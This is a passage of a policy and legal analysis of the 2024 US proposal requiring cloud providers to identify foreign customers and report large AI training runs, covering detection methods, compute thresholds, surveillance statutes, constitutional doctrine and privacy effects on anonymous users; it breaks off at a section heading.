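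The results have since improved. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The jobs included training, chatbots, physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work.

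When few customers are training, a 3 percent false-alarm rate can mean that most of the customers flagged are not. Take 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs. The classifier would flag 99 of those, but also about 300 of the 9,900 other jobs, so about three out of four flagged jobs would not be training runs. This estimate is rough because Rahman and Tajdari scored half-minute stretches of activity, not whole customers. A provider would watch for longer before acting, which would remove chance errors but would not help a customer whose simulation looks like training all day.

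Rahman and Tajdari note that the user of such a classifier can choose the confidence threshold for raising a flag. They expect a cloud company to set a high threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers, while a regulator would accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have reason to act more like the regulator, because it could face a penalty for failing to report but none for reporting a customer in good faith who turned out not to qualify.

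Other researchers measure electricity from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and took five-second recordings. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in the classifier's training data. Kimpson and colleagues used a meter for a whole data centre, which would reveal much less about any one customer. In their simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But their method detects the repeating cycle, so other equipment with a similar cycle can set it off, and they have not yet tested it in a real data centre.

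Numerical precision is too unreliable a clue for telling training from inference, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Training might seem to need more precise numbers, but developers have trained large models with low-precision ones.

A provider could also ask customers what they are running and check their answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends this for customers with enough hardware to train a leading model, with a follow-up inquiry when the classifier's result is uncertain. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single chip, comparing its current draw with earlier recordings of permitted work. Customers can explain themselves before anyone reports them, but they have to disclose their plans first.

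Even a perfect classifier could establish only that somebody was training a model. It could not establish whether that person was foreign or whether the model would be dangerous, which are also part of the question in the 2024 proposal.

### What would trigger a report

The reporting duty is in § 7.308 of the proposed rule, which AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents reproduces in full as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). A provider would have to report when it has "knowledge" that a foreign customer, or someone acting for one, is making a transaction that leads or could lead to a large AI model being trained. The duty covers models whose abilities "could be used" for hacking or other malicious activity online.

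Several of these terms have broad definitions. A "transaction" is any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", so a customer's proposal may count as one. "Training" means "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a comparatively small amount of new data.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2026 export rule, so awareness of a high probability is enough. It also includes having "reason to believe" something. A provider would therefore have to report once it had reason to believe that a transaction *could* lead to a model that *could* be misused.

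The proposal gives four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications meet the government's technical conditions. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The American company must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign one will use the credits to train such a model.

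In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the original specifications don't meet the conditions for reporting. After training begins, adjustments or new insights into the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them, and the duty to report begins at that point. A provider therefore can't determine once and for all whether it must report when it signs the contract. In the last example, the company that trains the model uses machines in somebody else's building, and it must file the report itself.

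### What the report contains and when it is due

The first half of the report identifies the customer and includes almost everything the provider must collect under the identification program, including the dated log of IP addresses. For a company, it also names the beneficial owners and gives the locations the training request came from.

The second half describes the training run. The provider must estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates, and supply "information on training practices", including the model of the main AI chip. It must also describe how the trained model's parameters are stored and protected, and list any security incidents in the past four years that gave outsiders access to the parameters or the model's source code.

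A provider can work out the number of operations and the chip type from its own records. It would usually have to ask the customer about dates and past break-ins, and customers have good reasons not to answer. A competitor who learned the size and timing of a training run would know how ambitious the next model is and roughly when to expect it. A list of past thefts could help future thieves and embarrass the company.

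The Department of Commerce added most of these reporting requirements itself. According to the department, President Biden's order required only the identity of the foreign person and the existence of the training run, and left the rest to the regulation. The department could have asked for more detail only when a run raised a particular concern, since its proposal already allows follow-up questions.

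The deadlines are short, so a provider may have to report a training run well before it begins. Suppose a Korean company signs a contract on 1 March 2027 for a training run starting on 1 June. If the provider already knows what the contract is for, it must report within 15 calendar days, by 16 March, eleven weeks before the run begins. The government would receive the customer's address, payment details and login records even if the company later cancelled the project.

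A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to the American provider, which must pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller learns 40 days after the transaction that a customer is training a large model, the provider has already missed its deadline by ten days. Providers would therefore probably make resellers question customers at the start, whether or not there is any sign of training.

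After the first report, the Bureau of Industry and Security may ask for more information on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The provider has 15 days to answer each request. Section 7.308 sets no limit on the number of requests, makes no exception for the contents of a customer's files, and doesn't require anyone to tell the customer about the report. Whether federal privacy law allows such reports without a subpoena or court order is disputed.

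The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $140 million training contract, that would be $280 million. An individual who breaks the rules wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### The pressure to monitor everyone

Section 7.308 does not require providers to search for training runs, so a company that keeps only billing records might expect to know and report little. That position is harder to maintain under § 7.304, because the annual certification form has providers describe their procedures for identifying foreign customers who train large models and list the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" they use to detect such training.

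The form asks only for a description, so a provider could answer that it has no such tools. But under § 7.305, the department would consider how likely foreigners were to train large models on the provider's machines when deciding whom to inspect, and it could then recommend changes or request an audit. Few compliance officers would want to report having no tools, especially when officials can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

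The proposal also lets the department exempt a provider from the identification program if the provider has a good system for preventing abuse. The exemption does not extend to § 7.308, so an exempt provider could stop collecting foreign customers' addresses but would still have to recognise the customers who trained large models.

Monitoring would be hard to confine to foreigners. The proposal exempts accounts that American customers open for their own use, but the reporting duty covers training "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. If an American consultancy trained a model for a client in Dubai, a provider that relied on the exemption could miss the run. To avoid this, the provider would have to ask its American customers who they were working for.

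How far this pressure reaches depends on the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a provider looking for the largest training runs can ignore the vast majority of jobs, because billing records show which few customers have enough chips. This is convincing if the threshold is high, and the provider then has no reason to install a classifier on a student's server. A low threshold leaves far more customers to examine, and it is harder to tell from their bills what they are doing.

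A determined customer can evade reporting by spreading a job over many small accounts, which complicates the argument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that many apparently separate customers may be one. A provider that took this advice would have to compare small accounts with one another. A high threshold helps here too. Heim and colleagues calculate that if the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, a developer of the next generation would have to split the work among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one.

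### Which models "could be used" for harm

The CDT objected that the central definition in § 7.308 fits almost any large model. Models that help people write software were already widely available in 2024, and the same skill can help attackers find and exploit flaws. Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported attackers using AI as a productivity tool. The proposal's list of malicious activities also includes disinformation and "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access. Even a model that can't write code can help with social engineering by writing convincing emails. The CDT concluded that any foreigner who wanted enough computing power to train a large model might be reported to the government.

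The proposal's wording could be stretched to cover a small fine-tuning job. Suppose a programmer in Nairobi downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters and spends a weekend fine-tuning it on a rented server with eight H100s, which costs her less than $800 at two dollars per chip-hour. She is foreign, she is "training" a large model under the proposal's definition, and the model could certainly write a fraudulent email.

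Under the last sentence of the department's definition, a model counts if it meets technical conditions that the department will publish in separate interpretive rules. The executive order had told the department to set such conditions and update them. The weekend job uses about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the order's provisional threshold of 10²⁶, so nobody would report her if a similar threshold applied to each run.

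This is a good answer to the claim that the rule would cover everyone, but it leaves two gaps. Under the text, a model counts *if* it meets the technical conditions, not *only if* it does, so a nervous provider could read the broad description as a second, independent test. Adding the word "only" would have fixed this. The conditions would also have to specify whether the operations used to train the original model count towards the total when somebody fine-tunes it. If they did, the weekend job could qualify because of training another company did years earlier.

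The department also asked for comments before it had issued the interpretive rules, as CDT noted, so the public had to judge a reporting duty without knowing whom it would cover. US agencies can generally issue interpretive rules without asking for comments first. The department could therefore have set a threshold that affected five companies and later lowered it to affect five thousand, with no further consultation.

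### How the threshold decides who is reported

The cost of reaching a threshold gives a rough idea of who would cross it. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so it would take about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about $140 million.

| Threshold (operations) | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
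|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 320 |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $140,000 | 32 |

These estimates cover a single successful run, and real projects need more compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* assumes 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, or about 130 million chip-hours, which is nearly twice the figure in the table. It also assumes the chips run somewhat less efficiently, but that explains only part of the difference. On either estimate, only large companies and governments could carry out a run the size of the one in the top row.

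Many university laboratories could raise the $140,000 in the bottom row, and the 32 chips fit into four ordinary AI servers. Biden's order used this row's threshold, 10²³, for developers' own reports on models trained mainly on biological data. A general reporting duty at 10²³ would send the government the home addresses and login records of academics and founders of small companies. At 10²⁶ most of the data would concern corporations, although the reports would still name their owners.

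Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it. Mistakes would then be rare, because hardly anyone would be near the threshold. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, when they wanted to set it at the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. But a fixed threshold is a set number of operations, and operations get cheaper over time. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the $140 million run would cost $17.5 million after six years, and the $140,000 run would cost $17,500. More developers would cross the threshold each year without doing anything more dangerous.

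Better chips have the same effect. A B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 30 million chip-hours instead of 69 million if developers used both chips equally efficiently. The effect also grows as developers train larger models. Egan and Heim noted that the computation used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months, and expected their scheme to cover more developers over time.

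Raising the threshold regularly would be the obvious remedy, but there is also a case for lowering it. Egan and Heim point out that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations may later need a tenth of that. A government worried about that ability would want to lower the threshold accordingly. Falling prices and the lower threshold would then both bring more people over it. Egan and Heim would also allow increases as society learned to manage the risks. Their review process considers risk and the burden on industry, and could easily include an estimate of how many individuals each change would expose.

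### When developers report on themselves

A government can also ask the developer about a training run. Under Biden's order, American developers had to report their own largest training runs, and cloud companies were to report those of foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed also using cloud companies' records to check the American developers' reports.

Newer laws rely on the developer to report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model does not pose such a risk. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish information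 about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their safety procedures. An earlier California bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities.

Self-reporting by developers intrudes much less on privacy. A developer knows whether it is training a model, so nobody has to infer this from power use or examine other customers. It also knows what the government has received and can correct mistakes. The EU notification covers the model and the company responsible for it, and doesn't require a dated list of staff logins.

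The case for asking the cloud company is that a dishonest developer won't report itself. This is a serious concern, particularly with a foreign developer that American officials can't easily inspect or fine. A cloud company's billing records are independent evidence and hard to falsify. But if a developer has already reported, a chip-hour total from the provider would be enough to check the amount of computation it claimed, without a telephone number or login history.

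Providers also vary in how independent they are from the developers they would report on. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and *Governing Through the Cloud* notes the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. A cloud company that owns part of its customer has a reason to overlook a missing report. Section 7.308 would not have covered these developers anyway, because they are American, but it would have applied in full to a small foreign laboratory that rented from a company with no stake in its success.

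## Who in government could obtain the records

A provider that followed the 2024 proposal would hold a file on the programmer in Nairobi, with her identity and login records. If she arranged to train a large enough model, the provider would also have to send most of that file to the Commerce Department. This reporting duty would be new, and a federal privacy statute from 1986 probably forbids most cloud companies from sending such reports. Other agencies could get the file through existing powers.

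### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act bars certain companies from knowingly giving customer records to the government unless officials use a subpoena, court order or warrant, or an exception applies. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2011, in a case about an Indian citizen's Hotmail account, that foreign customers have this protection too.

The SCA covers any "remote computing service", which it defines as a company that offers the public computer storage or processing over a communications network. CDT found this very similar to the 2024 proposal's definition of IaaS and concluded that the SCA would usually cover the cloud companies covered by the proposal. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since renting processors to anyone with a payment card closely fits the plain meaning of the SCA's definition.

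The legal process that officials need depends on which part of the file they want.

| Part of the file | What officials normally need | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, card or account number, length of service | Subpoena | A prosecutor using a grand jury, or an agency with subpoena powers |
| Dates and IP addresses of logins | Subpoena or court order (disputed) | As above, or a judge |
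| Other records, such as chip-hours and probably a passport copy | Court order | A judge, on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation |
| Code, training data, messages | Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause |

CDT wrote that the court-order rule "may" apply to the login log, and it was right to be tentative. Prosecutors would argue that Congress included session times and any "temporarily assigned network address" in the list of records available by subpoena, and that many IP addresses fit this description.

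Under § 7.308, the department would receive the customer's details without any of these steps. CDT concluded that a provider could not comply without violating the SCA. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups and academics, wrote in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that the duty "directly conflicts" with the statute and that the department had not explained how to reconcile them.

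Two former officials, Robert Litt and Richard Salgado, raised the same problem in the online journal Lawfare. They argued that the duty appears to conflict with the SCA, according to a summary by Morrison Foerster, Litt's law firm. Salgado had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department before handling law-enforcement requests at Google. Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, and his view is notable because he spent years defending the government's surveillance powers. CDT cites their article, so its analysis is not wholly independent of theirs.

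The exceptions in the Stored Communications Act don't seem to help the department. A provider may disclose records in an emergency only if someone is at risk of death or serious injury. It may also disclose them with the customer's consent, but the proposal doesn't require providers to ask for it.

In 2014 a federal appeals court blocked a similar law in Puerto Rico, which would have made telephone companies hand over the names and addresses of prepaid customers for a government registry. The court held that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) forbids such disclosures. Unlike Puerto Rico, the Commerce Department has a federal statute of its own to rely on.

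### The emergency-powers reply

The department's best reply relies on the statute behind the 2024 proposal, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. CDT argued that IEEPA's general provisions can't override the detailed rules in the SCA. This slightly understates the strength of the reply, because IEEPA lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest and also require any person to provide reports about them. The department could argue that Congress authorised exactly this kind of reporting.

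A general power to require reports doesn't show that Congress meant to include records it later protected. Congress passed the SCA nine years after granting that power and gave it its own list of exceptions, none for economic emergencies. Courts try to read two statutes so that both have effect, which is easy here because the department can demand reports from companies the SCA doesn't cover and use legal process for the rest. CDT probably has the better argument, but no court has ruled on it because the department never finalised the rule. Congress could end the dispute by adding an exception, as the Cloud Security Act would do for voluntary reports.

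Consent may be an easier way around the Stored Communications Act (SCA). *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019) concerned a New York City law that required Airbnb and HomeAway to report on their hosts every month. The law also required the companies to obtain the hosts' consent, but a notice that continued use of the website counted as consent was enough. A federal judge in Manhattan was not persuaded that the companies would probably win under the SCA, partly because their privacy policies already warned hosts about disclosure to the authorities.

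The Commerce Department could copy this by requiring every provider to add a similar sentence to its terms of service. That would be lawful under Engelmayer's reasoning, but programmers would have no real choice if every provider used the same sentence. His ruling on this point was also preliminary. If a court extended it much further, any company could give up its customers' statutory protection in the small print.

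### Companies the SCA does not cover

CDT suggested that the department could limit the reports to companies the SCA doesn't cover. The clearest examples are companies that don't serve the public, such as one that runs a data centre only for its own subsidiaries. A facility built for a single AI developer under a private contract might also fall outside the SCA, as might a consultancy that trains one model for one client. The SCA could therefore protect a student who rents a server by the hour but not some of the largest training runs, which the department most wants to know about.

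The Stored Communications Act limits when a company can give account records to the government, but it does not limit sharing them with other companies. A reseller could therefore send its report to the American provider, as the proposal requires, but the provider would break the law by forwarding it to the government.

Supporters of Section 7.308 can fairly argue that subpoenas cannot replace the reports it would require. The Bureau of Industry and Security can subpoena records in an export investigation, but it has to know which customer to ask about. The reports would identify customers officials had never heard of, which is their main value to the government. This is also why the Stored Communications Act (SCA) is such an obstacle, since it was written for officials who have already begun an investigation.

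The SCA could cause a smaller problem under the 2026 export rule when an American provider names its tenants in a licence application. But customers who rent hundreds of chips usually negotiate a contract, so the provider can ask for written consent.

### National security letters, preservation demands and secrecy

CDT accepted that the FBI could obtain a cloud customer's basic details with a national security letter. The FBI issues these letters without going to a judge when it considers the information relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The letters cover a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. The Justice Department concluded in 2008 that the FBI could not use them to demand other kinds of records.

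A letter would easily fit these limits if it asked who rented a server that a foreign spy agency used to attack a government network. A letter about a company that is only training a large model would be harder to justify. The statute names only communication services, so a company that rents out only processing power could contest CDT's assumption that the letters apply to it. Few companies contest the letters, partly because the FBI can forbid recipients to tell anyone about them unless a court intervenes.

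Officials can also order a provider to preserve a customer's data while they seek legal process. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, the provider must keep a copy for 90 days, a period officials can extend. They don't need a judge's approval and don't have to show any grounds for suspicion. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, described a case in which investigators had someone's emails preserved and took nine months to return with a warrant. The group considers the case typical of a growing practice.

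A preservation demand stops the customer from deleting the data but gives officials no access to it. Under the 2024 proposal, the programmer's identity records and login log would already be kept for years, so the demand would matter more for the code and training data on her rented disks.

Officials who obtain a customer's account records under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) don't have to notify her, so she might never learn of the request. The provider may tell her unless a court forbids it. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let prosecutors decide for themselves which subpoenas to the social-media company X would stay secret. *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order* explains that the SCA gives that decision to a court. A training report under § 7.308 would reach the government without a judge's involvement.

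### Foreign-intelligence collection

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States through American companies. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year, but not the individual targets. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The same article reports that Apple lists subscriber details, connection records and stored files among the data a FISA order can require.

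The programmer in Nairobi falls under Section 702 because she is a foreigner abroad who uses an American service, but an agency would still need an intelligence reason to target her. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists the approved subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. Training an AI model is not on that list, although officials could probably treat a state-backed laboratory as part of a foreign government.

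Section 702 has applied to remote computing services since Congress passed it in 2008, so it has always covered most cloud companies. It is less clear whether it covers data centre owners who only house other companies' machines. In April 2024 Congress extended the definition of a provider to other services with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which, as worded, includes many data centres. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, told Congress that the change brought in "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

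Supporters of the change described a much narrower definition. According to the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate intelligence committee meant it to cover only one type of technology company, which a secret court ruling had placed outside the old definition. The committee did not name the type, though press reports at the time said the dispute was about a data centre. The statement is useful evidence of Congress's intent, but the limit is not in the statute. S. 3893, a bill introduced in the current Congress, would narrow the definition.

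Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved the last set in March 2026 for one year. Companies must still comply in the meantime, and the Brennan Center puts the fine for ignoring a valid order at $250,000 a day or more.

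Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to revive Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which negotiators had not settled by mid-November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, backed renewing it before the new Congress meets. If Congress does nothing, officials will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a test that an ordinary freelance programmer would not meet.

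Civil-liberties groups want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect foreigners abroad, such as a programmer in Nairobi.

### Requests from other governments

American officials can obtain a customer's records even if the provider stores them abroad. *Access to Data Across Borders* (Daskal, 2017) recounts how the government served a warrant on Microsoft in December 2013 for emails stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant could not reach them. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to American law to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is, if officials have the right legal process.

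The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which other governments send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. British detectives investigating a serious crime can order an American cloud company to produce a customer's files without going through the US Justice Department, but they can't target Americans or anyone in the United States.

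Kenya has no agreement of this kind, so Kenyan police who wanted the programmer's code would have to ask the American government for help. Her account records have less protection, because the SCA's ban on disclosing them covers only a "governmental entity", which in the statute means an American federal, state or local body. The SCA therefore lets a provider voluntarily give her name and login history to the Kenyan police, although the provider's privacy policy or another country's law might prevent this. The Global Network Initiative warned that the 2024 proposal could harm civil-society groups and marginalised people around the world. The gap in the SCA makes this warning more plausible, because a provider that has verified a customer's name can give a hostile government much more.

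The same gap lets a provider pass account records to a private company, which can sell them to an American agency. More than 25 civil-society groups asked Congress in November 2026 to stop the government from buying data in this way.

### After one agency has the file

The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies disclose, so it no longer protects a customer once an agency has lawfully obtained her file. The Privacy Act of 1974 then limits what the agency can do with the file, but mainly for US citizens and permanent residents. Agencies can share even their records quite freely, because an agency may disclose them for any "routine use" it has announced in the Federal Register and may give them to a law-enforcement agency that requests them in writing. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another.

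Other limits depend on how the agency got the file. Secrecy rules restrict what prosecutors can do with grand jury evidence, and court-approved procedures govern who can search Section 702 data and how. Section 7.308 does not limit which agencies could read a training report. Federal employees can be prosecuted for leaking trade secrets, which gives the details of a training run some protection, but they could normally share those details lawfully with another agency for official purposes.

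Information supplied under the 2026 export rule will also reach departments other than Commerce. The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review export licence applications alongside Commerce, so if an operator names a tenant's shareholders in its application, officials in all four departments may read the names.

The law is unsettled on whether a second agency needs its own legal justification to search data the government already holds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a federal district court in 2025 became the first to require a warrant for certain searches of Section 702 data, and the case is on appeal. Even if the appeals court upholds the ruling, it would not directly protect a name and address in a Commerce Department database, because it concerns communications.

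### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant in criminal investigations. It probably does not protect a foreign customer abroad, such as a programmer in Nairobi. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, and courts have generally denied its protection to foreigners abroad since then. The Court's rulings on business records therefore matter mainly to people in the United States whose identities a provider checks, Americans abroad, and the cloud companies.

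Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers he dialled, because he had voluntarily given them to the telephone company. The same reasoning fits the name, address and card number that an American customer types into a cloud provider's sign-up form. If it applies, the customer has no constitutional objection to a subpoena for those details or to a standing requirement that the provider report them.

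In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. It held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The Court reasoned that the records revealed nearly everywhere he had gone, and that he hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense, because phones create them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one.

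The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History feature had placed Okello Chatrie's phone there. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

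Justice Kagan's broad opinion for five justices holds that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and it treats emails, documents and photographs as the user's own even when a company stores them. A cloud customer's code and training data look much like those documents. The opinion is helpful to cloud customers but changes little, because officials normally need a warrant for such files anyway.

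The login log is a harder case. Like *Chatrie*'s location data, it lets officials look back at a person's movements, and under the 2024 proposal it could cover many years. But an IP address may show only a city or a network, while Location History could place a phone within about 20 metres. Also, fewer people administer servers than carry phones. Before *Chatrie*, most courts refused to protect IP addresses. Fallon, a lawyer who wrote about the decision, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently denied protection even to Google searches. Those rulings now look less secure, but *Chatrie* does not clearly overturn them.

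If the Court protected the log, the government could no longer get it with only a subpoena, even if the SCA allows one. McCutcheon (2024) argued in *Impractical and Unconstitutional* that the statute was inconsistent with the Constitution after *Carpenter*.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have decided it on property law. He noted that Google's contract called the data the user's own information and let the user edit, export or delete it. A cloud customer can usually do the same with her files, but she can't edit or delete the provider's login log. Gorsuch's approach would therefore probably protect the files but not the log.

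Justice Alito's dissent would leave both kinds of account record unprotected. He argued that a customer who gives a company information for its business use accepts the risk that the company will share it. He also argued that courts did not treat orders to produce documents as searches until the late nineteenth century.

Customers could argue that the third-party doctrine doesn't cover records collected under an identity mandate, because the doctrine depends on voluntary sharing and federal law would require them to show their passports. Chatrie didn't need this argument. It is reasonable, but the Court rejected a similar one about bank records in 1976, and *Chatrie* left that decision standing.

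### The companies' own rights

Cloud companies have a stronger constitutional case than their customers. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city law that made them record guests' names, addresses and car details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to police on demand. The Supreme Court struck down the inspections because an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot, without first having a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. It left the duty to keep the records in place. *Patel* therefore gives cloud companies quite a lot of help in challenging a rule that makes them hand over records, but little in challenging a duty to store them.

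Engelmayer applied *Patel* to the New York law and temporarily blocked it. As the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019) pointed out, the decision rested on the companies' privacy rights, not the hosts'. Engelmayer reasoned that Airbnb had good business reasons to keep its customer records private, both to protect them from competitors and to reassure its users. Airbnb didn't waive its own rights by warning users that it might disclose their records to the authorities.

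The amount of data the companies would have to hand over each month troubled Engelmayer most. Had the law been in force in 2016, Airbnb would have reported more than 700,000 bookings, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts of breaking the law. The city's enforcement office had only ever sent the two companies 15 targeted subpoenas, so it could hardly show that ordinary methods had failed. The law also didn't restrict sharing the data with criminal investigators. Engelmayer worried that a city could use the same logic to collect every patient record or every restaurant payment. The parties settled in 2020, so the case never produced a final ruling.

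The 2024 proposal's reporting duty is narrower than New York's in that a provider would report only particular training transactions. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it might file a few reports a year. A court could find that reasonable, especially for a national-security purpose, and the government could cite older rulings that upheld compulsory reports by banks. With a threshold of 10²³, the reports would cover many customers under no suspicion and would start to resemble Airbnb's monthly handover.

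Section 7.308 gives a provider no hearing before a neutral official if it thinks a demand goes too far, which is a problem at any threshold. The department could fix this fairly easily by letting providers contest a report before any penalty applied. That would protect customers only if their providers were willing to argue for them.

### What European law would require

European customers have rights against the provider that most other foreigners lack. American cloud companies often serve Europeans through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg, which must comply with the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A Commerce Department regulation is not such an agreement, so a company could look for another ground in the GDPR's rules on transfers, but these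 are narrow. The "public interest" exception, for example, covers only interests that EU or national law recognises. It might cover a report about a particular cyberattack, but probably not a standing duty to report everyone who trains a large model.

In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an earlier EU-US agreement on data transfers, largely because American surveillance law, including Section 702, gave Europeans too little protection and no adequate way to complain. The current framework, from 2023, relies on an American executive order that limits signals intelligence and created a special court for complaints. An EU court upheld the framework in September 2025. Reports from cloud companies to the Commerce Department are not signals intelligence, so a Dutch researcher named in one probably could not use the complaints court.

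A provider could therefore face a GDPR fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for sending a report and an American penalty for withholding it. A consent clause like the one Engelmayer considered would not solve this in Europe, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a customer who can't rent a server without agreeing has not consented freely.

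## Anonymous use, free expression and people shut out

Some people would rather go without a server than show a passport, and others don't have a passport. Most of them will never train an AI model, but the 2024 proposal would still apply to them because its identity check covers ordinary rented servers as well as clusters of AI chips.

### Who rents a server without giving a name

The regulation, whose text AGORA reproduces, includes virtual private servers among the services it covers. A virtual private server is part of a physical machine that the customer controls as if it were a whole one. It costs a few dollars a month and is enough to run a website, store files or relay other people's traffic.

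Several kinds of lawful customer have reason to keep their names off a cloud account. A reporter may want to store leaked documents where nobody can connect them to her newsroom. A dissident may fear that her government will ask the hosting company who she is. People who help others get around censorship rent servers outside the censored country and pass traffic through them. Outline, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit, lets someone with little technical skill set up such a relay on a rented server, and volunteers run much of the Tor anonymity network on rented machines. Security researchers rent decoy servers to attract attackers and don't want them to learn who is watching. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) adds ordinary users who would rather keep their documents and photos on a server they control.

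A blogger could stay anonymous to her readers even if her host checked her identity and kept a copy of her passport. But the host's file on her could reach someone else through theft, a court order or a dishonest employee. That risk is much smaller than public exposure for most people, though it may be the main risk for a dissident whose government employs hackers.

It is less clear whether the proposal covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through another company's server. The Department of Commerce wrote in its preamble that the definition of infrastructure would include "proxy services", which could include VPNs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that VPNs fall outside the definition because a customer can choose a server's location but can't install software on it. That is the better reading, though a company facing penalties might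 not want to rely on it. If the proposal does cover VPNs, every foreign customer of an American VPN would have to identify herself. The coalition cites an estimate of 1.6 billion VPN users worldwide. Anyone who runs her own relay on a virtual private server is covered on either reading.

### The right to speak without a name

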